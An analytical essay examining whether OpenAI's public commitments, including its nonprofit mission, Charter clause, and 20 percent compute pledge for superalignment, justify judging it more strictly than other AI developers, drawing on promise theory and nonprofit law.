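# Did OpenAI's promises and borrowed trust justify judging it by a higher standard than other AI developers?

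## What OpenAI promised and how the complaint of unfairness arose

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Over the next eight years, its leaders made several unusually specific public promises about how they would behave as the technology grew more powerful. Many of OpenAI's critics judge it by those promises. Its defenders, and a few people who don't much like the company, say this is unfair because OpenAI takes more blame than competitors that do much the same things and never promised anything.

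In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, is harder. As Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever explained in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the alignment methods of the time relied on human supervision, and humans can't reliably supervise such a system.

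Compute is the computing capacity that developers need to train, run and study AI models. It is expensive, and teams inside a company compete for it. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, described a compute budget that OpenAI reassesses every quarter, so promising compute to one team in practice means withholding it from others. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Besides OpenAI, the main ones are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit.

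### Ten events, 2015 to 2026

- On December 11, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in commitments from funders.
- In March 2017 a grantmaker concerned with catastrophic risks, Open Philanthropy (2017), announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years and a seat on OpenAI's board for its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky.
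- In 2018 OpenAI published the Charter, which contains a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned and safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first (the stop-and-assist clause).
- On March 11, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, which could raise money from investors whose returns had a ceiling.
- On July 5, 2023, OpenAI launched its Superalignment team and promised to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to superintelligence alignment (the compute pledge).
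- On November 17, OpenAI (2023) announced that its board had removed Altman as chief executive, and by November 29, as Fortune (2023) reported, Altman officially had the job back under a new three-member board.
- In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike, who led the Superalignment team, both left, and OpenAI folded the team's work into its other research groups, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).
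- On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization that, as board chair Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, described it, turned the business into a public benefit corporation and left the nonprofit in control with equity worth about $130 billion.
- On April 26, 2026, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published a new list of principles that keeps the company's mission and has no stop-and-assist clause.
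- On May 18, 2026, a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, as Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported.

OpenAI was a small organization when it made its early promises. In March 2019 it employed around 100 people, and its leaders said they were building new technology and leaving commercial products aside. They wanted outside investors because the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and they had decided to scale up much faster than they first planned. One could argue in their defense that nobody in 2015 or 2018 knew what the work would cost, but that defense doesn't cover the compute pledge. OpenAI made that pledge in July 2023, when ChatGPT was famous and the company knew very well what compute was worth, and its leaders chose the figure of 20 percent themselves.

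When the board announced in November 2023 that it had fired Altman, the directors recalled their responsibility to preserve the principles of the Charter, but the reason they gave for removing him was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They cited no broken pledge and no unsafe product, so the announcement does not establish that they were enforcing the old promises. Most of OpenAI's staff revolted, and Altman returned within days. Of the four directors who remained after his removal, only Adam D'Angelo appears on the new board that Altman and Taylor presented to employees in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. The episode is therefore better evidence about how much power the nonprofit's board really had than about whether anyone had broken a promise.

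### Who the critics are

The people who hold OpenAI to its word don't form a camp, and they would probably disagree about which word matters most.

AI safety researchers mainly fear that a frontier developer will build something it cannot control, so they treat a company's promises as a sign of how much care it will take later. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) compares developers' safety practices and gives recommendations for each company. It recommended that OpenAI rebuild the safety staff it had lost and show renewed commitment to its "original mission", and that Google DeepMind adopt, among other things, a full whistleblowing policy that would match OpenAI's standard of transparency. The report thus held OpenAI to its founding purpose and also used it as an example for a competitor, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety researchers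 are simply hostile to the company.

Former employees have a more personal grievance. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Altman conceded part of this, replying that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who joined in 2022 and left in April 2024, told the news site Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. By that August, Fortune (2024) had named eight others who had left, among them the cofounder John Schulman. These people are worth listening to mainly because they saw the company from the inside. The anonymous accounts are harder to weigh. Kahn's half-dozen sources on the Superalignment team withheld their names because they feared for their jobs or their equity, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the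 time did threaten the equity of anyone who criticized the company. Altman called the clause embarrassing and said OpenAI had never enforced it.

Nonprofit lawyers and others who watch over charities have an argument that doesn't depend on any view about AI. If people give an organization money and tax privileges because it serves the public, they want to know what happens when it starts to serve investors, as they would with a hospital. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) mocked the capped-profit company for switching sectors "willy-nilly" and asked what would become of the mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also took up the matter. OpenAI negotiated with their offices for nearly a year before it completed the recapitalization, and changed the plan as a result.

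Musk's lawsuit belongs with this group, but it fits awkwardly. He put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed a charitable trust. He left the board in early 2018, when OpenAI was still telling readers to expect a statement of principles in the coming months, so his case rested on the founding and had little to do with the Charter. He also owns a competitor, xAI, which gives OpenAI's defenders an obvious reason to discount his claims. Neither side gains much from the verdict on the substance, because the jury, whose role was advisory, decided only that the deadline for suing had passed, and the judge adopted its finding. Musk promised to take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according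 to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety and the treatment of employees, including whether OpenAI would honor the compute pledge. The United States then had no general law on frontier AI and relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments, so a pledge that a company could quietly drop was a problem for Congress as well as for the researchers who had counted on it.

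Journalists and commentators mostly check statements against conduct. Kahn drew the widest conclusion from the compute story, asking whether anyone should trust OpenAI's other public commitments. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded from the pledge and the end of the Superalignment team that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That is a big step, since a company can believe in a danger and still use its chips elsewhere. Gioino (2026) reported that the restructured company had dropped all safety language from its mission statement. That complaint is about wording, and it is weaker than the complaint about chips that never arrived.

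These arguments are independent, so refuting Musk's would not refute Leike's, or vice versa. A lawyer who thinks the 2019 restructuring was improper may have no opinion about superintelligence. Leike's account of a safety team short of compute would be just as worrying if OpenAI had been an ordinary company from the start.

### The reply that OpenAI is singled out

The complaint of unfairness predates the compute pledge. In 2022 people who worked on AI risk were arguing online about whether OpenAI did more harm than good, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, was among its harsher critics. *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* records how Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied when someone asked whether he agreed. Soares thought about OpenAI roughly what he thought about the other organizations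 trying to build AGI, so he felt a little odd singling it out. The same post says that in an ideal world the field would publish almost no research that makes AI more capable. Soares wanted the blame spread more evenly, but he wasn't defending OpenAI, and he seems to have thought all these organizations deserved a lot of blame.

Others in those discussions thought OpenAI received an unfair amount of criticism compared with the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, or with smaller startups. They suggested three reasons. OpenAI was at the front of the field. Many of its employees moved in the same social circles as its critics, who therefore noticed what it did. It also talked publicly about alignment while other companies ignored the subject, so critics expected more of it and were more disappointed when it fell short.

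The first two points have decent answers. If a company leads the field, its choices matter more, so it makes sense to watch it more closely. If it also gains goodwill from friendships with people who worry about AI risk, those people have some duty to check that it deserves that goodwill, and they are better placed to do so than most outsiders. The third point is more troublesome because if talking about a danger brings more criticism than ignoring it, companies may learn to ignore it.

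In 2022 critics could already cite OpenAI's nonprofit mission and Charter, but much of the dispute was about tone, publicity and influence. The compute pledge gave them a more specific commitment to cite, with a percentage, a date and a four-year period. When the Superalignment team ended ten months later, people debating whether OpenAI was being judged fairly had a concrete case to discuss.

Axios, reporting on that case, described OpenAI as a nonprofit "founded to protect the world" that had come to resemble an impatient Silicon Valley startup. Further down, it noted that Google and Meta had also broken up or scattered their safety and responsibility teams, and that all the companies defended the change by saying that safety work does better when it is spread through the company. A defender of OpenAI will say that three companies did the same thing and only one made the headline. A critic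 will say that OpenAI's conduct differed because only OpenAI had announced, ten months earlier, that it was setting aside a fifth of its compute for this work.

### The question

The four possible grounds for holding OpenAI to a higher standard are its nonprofit mission, the stop-and-assist clause, Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat, and the compute pledge. The question is whether they justify judging OpenAI more strictly than developers that never made such pledges but otherwise behaved the same way.

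Whether OpenAI has behaved well overall is a separate question. OpenAI could be more careful than Meta or xAI in nearly everything it does and still owe an explanation for a promise that neither of them made. If it turned out to be more reckless than all its competitors, it would deserve a harsher verdict under a standard that applied equally to everyone, regardless of the Charter.

A critic who wants to be stricter with OpenAI than with other developers needs a reason that applies only to OpenAI. In the 2026 principles, Altman accepts that the company deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny" because of the weight of what it is doing, but that reason covers any company building AI of comparable power, including one that has never published any principles. Suppose two developers each give 3 percent of their compute to alignment, and one of them had promised 20 percent. Neglecting the research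 endangers the public about equally in both cases, so the critic has to say what the broken promise adds to that danger, and to whom the company owes the difference.

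## What a higher standard means, and when a promise creates one

In December 2022, seven months before OpenAI made the compute pledge, a commenter on *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* complained that OpenAI received too much criticism. The post appeared on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. The commenter thought OpenAI was trying harder to make AI safe than every other major developer except probably Anthropic and DeepMind, and wrote that it had become "a heretic rather than an infidel" by discussing alignment in public.

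A second commenter answered that OpenAI's lead in the field and its friendships with its critics were reasons to scrutinize it more, and compared it to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed a month earlier and whose founder had been a prominent donor in the same circles. The commenter also said that OpenAI had its employees sign agreements not to disparage it, and that it liked to describe its alignment work but didn't seem keen to discuss the shortcomings. That kind of publicity might be worse than silence, because it could give people a false sense of security.

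The post itself, which Rob Bensinger wrote from Nate Soares's notes, partly supports both views. Soares thought OpenAI took the danger about as seriously as DeepMind did, maybe slightly less seriously than Anthropic, and more seriously than most of the other big names. He still thought OpenAI did more harm than good, because its work on making AI more capable outweighed everything else it did.

The people in this exchange were arguing about talk of danger, and none of them accused OpenAI of breaking a promise. A company that talks about a danger may mislead people, but it commits itself to act only when it makes a pledge. Whether a pledge justifies a higher standard depends on what people mean by "a higher standard."

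### Four meanings

People who say that OpenAI should meet a higher standard could mean any of these:

- More scrutiny: critics read OpenAI's statements more closely, ask it for evidence more often and write about it more, without thinking its conduct any worse than a competitor's.
- A higher bar: the same act counts as a failure at OpenAI and as acceptable elsewhere.
- An added charge: every developer faces the same bar, but OpenAI also has to answer for breaking its word.
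- Less belief: critics give less weight to what OpenAI says it will do next.

A promise easily justifies more scrutiny, at least of the thing promised. If a company names a percentage and a date, outsiders have something to check. But people who look harder at one company will find more wrong with it, so they shouldn't compare the number of faults they find there with the number known at a company nobody was watching. Uneven attention can also make a company look better. Soares worried that he heard more about OpenAI's efforts to keep its research secure than about DeepMind's simply because he spent more time in the San Francisco Bay Area.

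It is much harder to justify a higher standard with a promise. At most, a promise raises the standard for the promised act. A pledge about compute can't make OpenAI's treatment of copyright worse than identical treatment by Google. Critics who argue that OpenAI should be better at everything because it promised compute need a further argument.

A higher standard is best understood here as an added charge. In Riedener and Schwind's *The Point of Promises*, Alice already ought to attend a farewell for an old friend who is emigrating, and she then promises to come. If she stays away, he can complain both that she was a bad friend and that she broke her promise. Similarly, if every frontier developer ought to spend seriously on alignment, one that promised to and didn't has done two things wrong, while a competitor that also didn't but never promised has done one.

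If a company's last pledge produced little, people should expect less of its next one. This lower expectation is a prediction, and critics shouldn't treat it as a punishment. It doesn't mean people should trust a company that has never promised anything, because that company has no record of keeping its word either.

Distrust of OpenAI also makes the added charge harder to support. Philosophers know a version of the problem as the Profligate Pal, a case that T. M. Scanlon discusses and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) counts among the difficulties for theories like his. The pal has broken so many promises that his friends no longer expect him to keep the next one. If the duty to keep a promise comes from the expectations it creates, he seems to owe them nothing. That can't be right, but critics who say that nobody should ever have believed OpenAI still weaken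 their own claim that people reasonably relied on it.

### The argument in steps

The case for blaming OpenAI more than a developer that behaved the same way runs as follows:

1. OpenAI made a pledge, publicly and voluntarily.
2. Other people relied on the pledge.
3. OpenAI gained from making it.
4. OpenAI broke or abandoned the pledge, and nobody with the right to release it from the pledge had done so.
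5. OpenAI therefore deserves some blame that a developer with the same conduct and no pledge doesn't deserve.

Much of the recent evidence on these premises comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman for The New Yorker. They found that people close to him had privately questioned whether he could be trusted to lead OpenAI, as Semafor reported in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (April 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their article at length in *OpenAI #16* and adds his own, mostly hostile commentary.

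Premise 1 clearly holds for the compute pledge, which specified an amount and a period. It also holds for the stop-and-assist clause, but that promise is conditional, so a critic must show that the condition has been met before claiming a breach. The 2015 founding announcement mostly described OpenAI's purpose. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman went further in private and told early recruits that OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat involve no such pledge, so the argument that they justify a higher standard has to rest on inherited trust instead.

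The best evidence for premise 2 is that programmers took significant pay cuts to work at the nonprofit. Most people who read the Charter made no such sacrifice. Soares liked a lot of it and gave it more weight than Yudkowsky did as a good sign about OpenAI's internal culture. He relied on it in a sense, but fairly weakly, since at most it left him with a mistaken opinion.

Leike supported premise 3 when he told the two reporters that the Superalignment team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If so, the announcement helped OpenAI keep researchers who might otherwise have left. Critics don't strictly need this premise, because people can break promises that never benefited them. It matters most on the view of the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought of promising as a social practice with rules. On his account, someone who accepts the benefits of a fair practice has to follow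 its rules, and is a free rider if they don't. A developer that promised nothing took no such benefits, so it isn't free riding, though it may be at fault in other ways.

The facts behind premise 4 are the most disputed. Four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it saved its best hardware for profitable work. An employee who posts under the name roon says alignment is still one of the company's largest and most compute-rich research programs. If that is true, OpenAI may have kept part of the promise by other means, but that wouldn't show that anyone had released it from the rest.

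How much extra blame OpenAI deserves, and who may blame it, depend on why breaking a promise is wrong. The four premises don't determine either one, even if they are all true.

### Who receives a public promise

An ordinary promise has a recipient, whom philosophers call the promisee. We owe it to everyone not to harm them, but a person who makes a promise owes the promised act only to the promisee. If a company announces on its website that it will do something for the good of the world, it isn't obvious who the promisee is.

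If the company broke a promise, Scanlon would say it wronged the people whose expectations it set out to create. His principle of fidelity applies when A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knows that B wants to be sure of it, means to make B sure, and has good reason to think this has worked. B must also know all this, and A must know that B knows. A must then do it unless B consents to A's not doing it or A has some special justification. This is true even if B has lost nothing. In his encyclopedia summary, *Promising*, Scanlon (1998) distinguishes theories on which breaking a promise violates the rules of a social practice from theories on which it directly wrongs the person let down. His own theory is of the second kind.

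By that test, the alignment researchers at OpenAI are clear promisees. They wanted the compute, the company knew they did, and it told them they would get it. Leike's position is a little odd, because he was depending on a promise he had helped announce on the company's behalf. Outside researchers and worried members of the public may qualify too, if OpenAI meant to reassure them. Judith Jarvis Thomson, another philosopher, set a stricter test. She thought of a promise as an invitation to rely on it, meaning to make plans around it. On a view like hers, the programmer who accepted a lower salary has a strong complaint, while someone who read the Charter and only felt reassured has a weak one or none.

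Owens (2006) takes a different approach in *A Simple Theory of Promising*, starting from why people want promises. He writes that many philosophers hold that promising serves an "information interest", meaning that people want to know what others will do. He agrees that they want this, but thinks they often also want authority. If a friend promises to drive you home, you gain the right to insist on the lift, and Owens thinks people value that right for its own sake, not only because it helps them plan.

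The two interests lead to different verdicts on a company that openly changes its mind. Suppose a developer announces a year in advance that it will miss its compute target. People who wanted information can plan accordingly, so most of the damage to them is gone, but anyone who had authority has still lost it, because whether the developer could stop was partly their decision. I suspect most people's reactions to corporate pledges mix up the two interests. They are much angrier when a company drops a pledge quietly than when it withdraws one publicly, which suggests that they care a lot about information, but they don't usually think a public announcement settles the matter.

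The general public is the hardest case. A promisee normally has to accept a promise, or at least have the chance to refuse it, and the public had no such chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to solve this problem. Hallie Liberto argues that people can accept a promise retroactively, even if they were absent when the promisor spoke or the promisor hadn't yet identified them. Albrecht suggests that a promisor can accept on someone else's behalf, but only if the promisor is already responsible for that person, as parents are when they promise a small child a good education. OpenAI has no such responsibility for humanity. Kyle Fruh thinks that oaths, such as the one doctors swear, bind the people who take them without having any recipient at all. OpenAI's mission and parts of its Charter look more like such oaths, while the compute pledge looks more like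 an ordinary promise that other people also heard.

Only the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. A researcher on the Superalignment team could have given up their own claim to the promised compute, but everyone else's claim would have remained. Murati couldn't release the company because she was one of its executives, and Altman couldn't release it by publishing new principles. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that a person who makes a promise only to himself isn't bound, because whoever can bind can also release. If OpenAI may cancel its public commitments whenever it likes, they were promises only to itself and never bound it.

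It would also be uncomfortable if no one could waive a promise made to the whole world, because a company might then have to carry out a foolish pledge forever. Some philosophers accept something close to this for vows, but it seems too strict for a company in a fast-moving field, so such promises should be able to lapse in some other way.

### When circumstances change

Riedener and Schwind offer a reasonable way to decide what a promise requires. They think every valid promise has a point, which is a reason to do the promised thing for the promisee's sake. The promisor communicates this point, openly or by implication, when making the promise. For example, Alice promises Brandon she'll be at the pub at eight, and the point is to have a drink together. If a curfew at 8:01 makes the drink impossible, she no longer has to turn up. If there is no curfew but she arrives at eight and leaves a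 minute later, she wrongs him even though she did what she said.

The point of a promise also determines what counts as an acceptable substitute. Suppose Eve promises to wear a red jacket so that Joel can find her in a crowd. She can wear a yellow coat instead if it is just as easy to see and she tells him in time. But Alice can't send Brandon Led Zeppelin records instead of spending the evening with him, even if they might cheer him up just as much. Music and a friend's company are different kinds of good, and he could reasonably prefer the company, so she needs his permission to make the swap.

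OpenAI's defenders could argue that the company may replace what it pledged with something that serves the same purpose. The compute pledge was meant to make superintelligence safe, and the 20 percent figure mattered only as a means to that end. If someone solved alignment tomorrow, the pledge would lapse. If OpenAI found that its researchers could do equally good work with half the chips, it could keep the rest, provided it told people. When it says that safety work does better spread through the company, it is in effect offering such a substitute. Critics will reply that work on making current products behave well is valuable but isn't what they were told to expect. Who is right depends on what the dispersed teams do, and OpenAI can't settle that simply by declaring the two kinds of work equivalent.

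A change of mind by the company's leaders excuses much less. Riedener and Schwind imagine Rose, who promises a fellow Christian, Sam, that she'll help baptize his daughter, and then loses her faith. She still owes him her help if he could hear her new arguments and reasonably go on believing in baptism. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff". He may be right to have changed his mind, but the people who joined or stayed because of the pledge can still reasonably believe that superintelligence is dangerous. As long as they can, his change of mind doesn't cancel what the company owes them.

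Cost is also a weak excuse for breaking a promise. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that a promise gives the promisor a reason to do the promised thing and also a reason to set aside many of the considerations against doing it. A company that promises chips for safety research knows that its product teams will want them, so their demand is the sort of consideration it has agreed to ignore. It hasn't agreed to ignore everything, though, and if it needed all its computers for a week to stop an attack on its users, it could fairly take them.

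Murati's reported remark hurts OpenAI more than it helps. Changed circumstances can excuse a broken promise, but they can't excuse one that was unrealistic when OpenAI made it. Either nobody had checked whether OpenAI could keep the commitment, or somebody knew it couldn't. Mowshowitz describes a similar experience. Someone offered to fund a company he might start, waited while he gave up other opportunities and damaged a close friendship, and then told him the terms weren't realistic. He admits he should have seen it coming and is still angry, which seems about right, because being naive about a promise doesn't shift the fault away from the person who made it.

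Breaking a promise doesn't always end the duty to keep it. If a father promises his children to give up smoking for the sake of his lungs, and then smokes at a party, he can't conclude that the promise is over and buy another pack. The reason for the promise still applies. OpenAI's compute pledge runs until the middle of 2027, and if the reason for it still holds, OpenAI still owes as much of the promised compute as it can deliver.

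### From a good thing to do to a duty

Before July 2023, OpenAI had good reasons to fund alignment research but arguably no duty to give it any particular share of its compute. Riedener and Schwind think a promise can turn such a reason into a duty by strengthening it and protecting it against competing reasons. On their view, a promise can't create a duty unless there is already some reason for the act.

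They compare two ways a promise might strengthen an existing reason. On the additive view, it adds a fixed amount to the reason's strength. On the multiplicative view, which they prefer, it multiplies that strength. Suppose, for illustration, that a trivial reason has a strength of 2 and a grave one a strength of 50. Adding 3 raises them to 5 and 53, while doubling raises them to 4 and 100, a much larger increase for the grave reason. The multiplicative view fits ordinary judgment better, since someone who promises to pass on your regards has barely any duty to do it, while someone who promises an imprisoned friend to look after her daughter has taken on a great deal.

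If that's right, the promise-based standard depends partly on the danger. Breaking a promise about superintelligence is worse than breaking one about office furniture, mainly because superintelligence could hurt people. OpenAI's critics sometimes sound as if breaking a pledge were equally dishonorable whatever the pledge was about.

### Two developers at 1.5 percent

Imagine two developers with 100,000 chips each. Each gives 1,500 chips, or 1.5 percent, to alignment research of the same quality. One had promised 20 percent, or 20,000 chips, and the other had promised nothing.

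As far as the research goes, the two companies are equally safe or unsafe, because each has 1,500 chips for the job. But the company that made the pledge is 18,500 chips short of what it promised, so its researchers have a complaint that the other company's researchers don't have, and the public has reason to discount its next announcement. Lowering its safety grade as well would be a mistake, because that would count the broken promise twice.

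Now suppose the pledger gives 10,000 chips instead of 1,500. That is still only half of what it promised, while its silent competitor has broken no promise. But the pledger is doing more than six times as much research as its competitor, and a critic who ranked the silent company higher overall would be valuing a clean record over people's safety. A broken promise can count against a company without making its overall record worse than everyone else's.

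The two companies in the example pose the same danger only if nobody acted on the promise. Suppose fifty good researchers join the pledger because they expect 20,000 chips, then spend two years queuing for computer time when they could have worked somewhere better equipped. Or suppose a legislator drops a bill because he decides that the industry is policing itself. The promise has then made the world less safe than silence would have, even though the two laboratories look identical from the inside. The second commenter worried about this false sense of security in 2022, and it's the strongest reason to treat a broken pledge as more than bad manners. But a critic who says that OpenAI's pledge made people less safe should be able to point to someone who did something differently because of it.

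### The standard that covers everyone

Soares reached a harsh verdict without relying on any of this. He wanted all the main developers to stop trying to make AI more capable, and he thought that none of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic came close to meeting his institute's conditions for a project that could handle AGI safely. This stakes-based standard depends on how much harm a developer could do and how well prepared it is, so it applies even to a company that has never promised anything.

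Such a standard can still be stricter for some developers than others, because they aren't all equally dangerous. If OpenAI has the most powerful models, it should face the most demanding safety requirements. If a competitor overtakes it, the strictest requirements should move to the competitor, but OpenAI's promises would still apply only to OpenAI.

Some of the people Farrow and Marantz interviewed still believe that those building AI should be judged more strictly than executives in other industries. When the reporters asked Altman whether running an AI company required unusual integrity, he replied that lots of businesses could have a huge impact on society, good or bad, but he later sent them a statement saying that the job did demand a heightened level of integrity. According to thezvi, he had answered such questions with a plain yes until recently. Either answer would apply equally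 to the heads of OpenAI's competitors.

They also found that the vast majority of the people they interviewed agreed that Altman now asks to be judged by different standards from the ones he first proposed. The interviewees weren't a random sample, and some had left OpenAI after falling out with him, so the size of the majority doesn't prove much. But if the interviewees are right, Altman can't reasonably complain that hostile outsiders invented the original standard, because he helped write it when OpenAI needed recruits and goodwill.

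He can still revise his ideals, as anyone can, and a chief executive who discovers that an old one was naive should probably admit it. A promise is harder to revise because other people have already acted on it. Altman can now decide that a pure nonprofit was never going to work, but programmers relied on his word years ago when they accepted lower pay to join one.

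## The nonprofit mission as a legal duty

A programmer who took lower pay because Altman said OpenAI would stay a pure nonprofit has a fair complaint, but probably not one a court would hear. But OpenAI wrote the nonprofit's purpose into its articles of incorporation, the founding document that a corporation files with a state, and state officials can sue a charity if its directors ignore its purpose.

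The articles that OpenAI filed in April 2020 give OpenAI's purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and they rule out "the private gain of any person". Both phrases appear in an open letter from the campaign Not For Private Gain (2025), which opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure. OpenAI's Charter makes a broader claim, that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, such as a trustee's duty to a child whose money she manages. A company can't take on such a duty to humanity just by publishing a web page, but the Charter's claim had some legal backing. OpenAI was a charity, and the contract governing its later for-profit company put the mission and the Charter ahead of profit.

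### Who can enforce it

If a company's directors neglect their duties, its shareholders can sue. A charity has no shareholders, and humanity as a whole can't sue, so American states rely on the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, to enforce the duties of a charity's directors. Kathy Jennings of Delaware has authority over OpenAI because it incorporated there, and Rob Bonta of California has authority because the charity's assets are there. The letter relies on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case about a charitable foundation, which held that the people who control such an organization have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets.

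Courts in Delaware and California read articles of incorporation much as they read contracts. Delaware judges keep to the plain wording unless it is ambiguous. California judges will also consider outside evidence if the wording could reasonably have the meaning someone proposes, so Altman's old interviews might count for more there.

Charity law avoids most of the problems with promises made to the whole world. The public is the beneficiary without having to accept anything, and an official can enforce the duty or agree to changes on the public's behalf. No official has that role for the compute pledge.

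The weakness is that enforcement depends on the attorney general's willingness to act. In California, a private person can ask to become a relator, someone who brings a case in the attorney general's name. According to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), Attorney General Rob Bonta refused this status to Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, in April 2025. Musk could continue suing on his own behalf but not on behalf of the people of California.

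Two letters about chatbot safety show what difference the duty makes in practice. A group of 44 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies with concerns about children who use chatbots. Bonta and Jennings then wrote to OpenAI separately, after deaths that they called unacceptable. They wanted the whole industry to deploy AI safely, but with OpenAI, unlike Meta, they could also cite the company's charitable mission. Value the Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* reports that they called safe deployment "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and said their offices would enforce it.

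### What the mission bought

OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit, according to Not For Private Gain. That is about an eighth of the $1 billion in commitments it announced in 2015.

Reports of the trial put Musk's contribution at $38 million, while his November 2024 request for an injunction referred to $44 million in contributions between 2016 and 2020. Either amount is roughly 30 percent of the total. OpenAI argued at trial that his direct donations had stopped in 2017, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so the larger figure may include other kinds of support.

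The nonprofit was also a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Public charities pay no federal income tax on their charitable work, and donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income. The exemption can't have been worth much to a laboratory with little income, but the deduction makes large gifts considerably cheaper for wealthy donors, and other taxpayers in effect cover the difference.

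The benefit in recruitment is harder to measure. Programmers took pay cuts to join, as Farrow and Marantz found, but the founders never meant to rely on self-sacrifice. In a May 2015 email quoted in the open letter, Altman proposed a nonprofit that would own the technology on the world's behalf while its staff got "startup-like compensation if it works".

OpenAI also had goodwill, which its leaders used in public. In May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee that the company's unusual structure kept it focused on its long-term mission. He listed the safeguards: the nonprofit controlled the business, its directors had to serve the mission, most of them were independent, investors' profits were capped, and the nonprofit would govern any AGI. He was reassuring people who might have regulated him. Nineteen months later, OpenAI proposed to give up most of these safeguards. Altman had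 also said in 2018 that OpenAI published its Charter "so the public would hold us accountable", which makes it hard for OpenAI to complain when people try to do that.

### The capped-profit company

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donors would never give enough to cover the billions of dollars they expected to spend on computing and staff. Altman later said that they had tried and failed to raise the money as a nonprofit. Donors had given only a small fraction of a billion dollars in total, which supports his account.

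The nonprofit therefore set up a for-profit company and controlled it through a manager company it wholly owned. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Both groups had to sign agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of board members could own a stake, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Accounts conflict on how Karnofsky, then a board member, voted on the new structure.

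OpenAI's 2019 change was a fairly careful response to a real shortage of money. A charity may own a business, and OpenAI had stated in writing that its purpose came first. The change broke Altman's reported assurance to recruits much more clearly than it broke OpenAI's articles of incorporation.

OpenAI also made its commitment harder to escape by declaring in its 2019 announcement that it was bound to its mission, legally and personally, "regardless of how the world evolves". People who make a promise can normally appeal to changed circumstances, but OpenAI gave up much of that excuse in advance with this wording. It appealed to changed circumstances in May 2025 to explain why it was dropping the profit caps, saying that they had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate but no longer did in a world with many.

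### The plan to end nonprofit control

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would hold shares in the corporation and spend its money on health care, education and science.

OpenAI again cited its need for capital, arguing in court papers that it couldn't offer investors and employees ordinary shares as its competitors could. Some recent investors had insisted on terms that would release them from funding commitments, or return their money with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure. Bonta's office asked the company how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

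The open letter reached the two attorneys general on April 17, 2025. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it, including Page Hedley and Kokotajlo, as did several law professors and three Nobel laureates: the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They mainly argued that no sale price could make up for the nonprofit losing control of OpenAI, because the nonprofit exists to make AGI go well and couldn't buy comparable influence over AGI with the proceeds. They compared the sale to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

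A charity usually can't swap its purpose for another worthy one, just as Alice can't keep a promise to spend the evening with Brandon by sending him records. Hospitals and schools are valuable, but funding them isn't a substitute for the nonprofit having a say over AGI.

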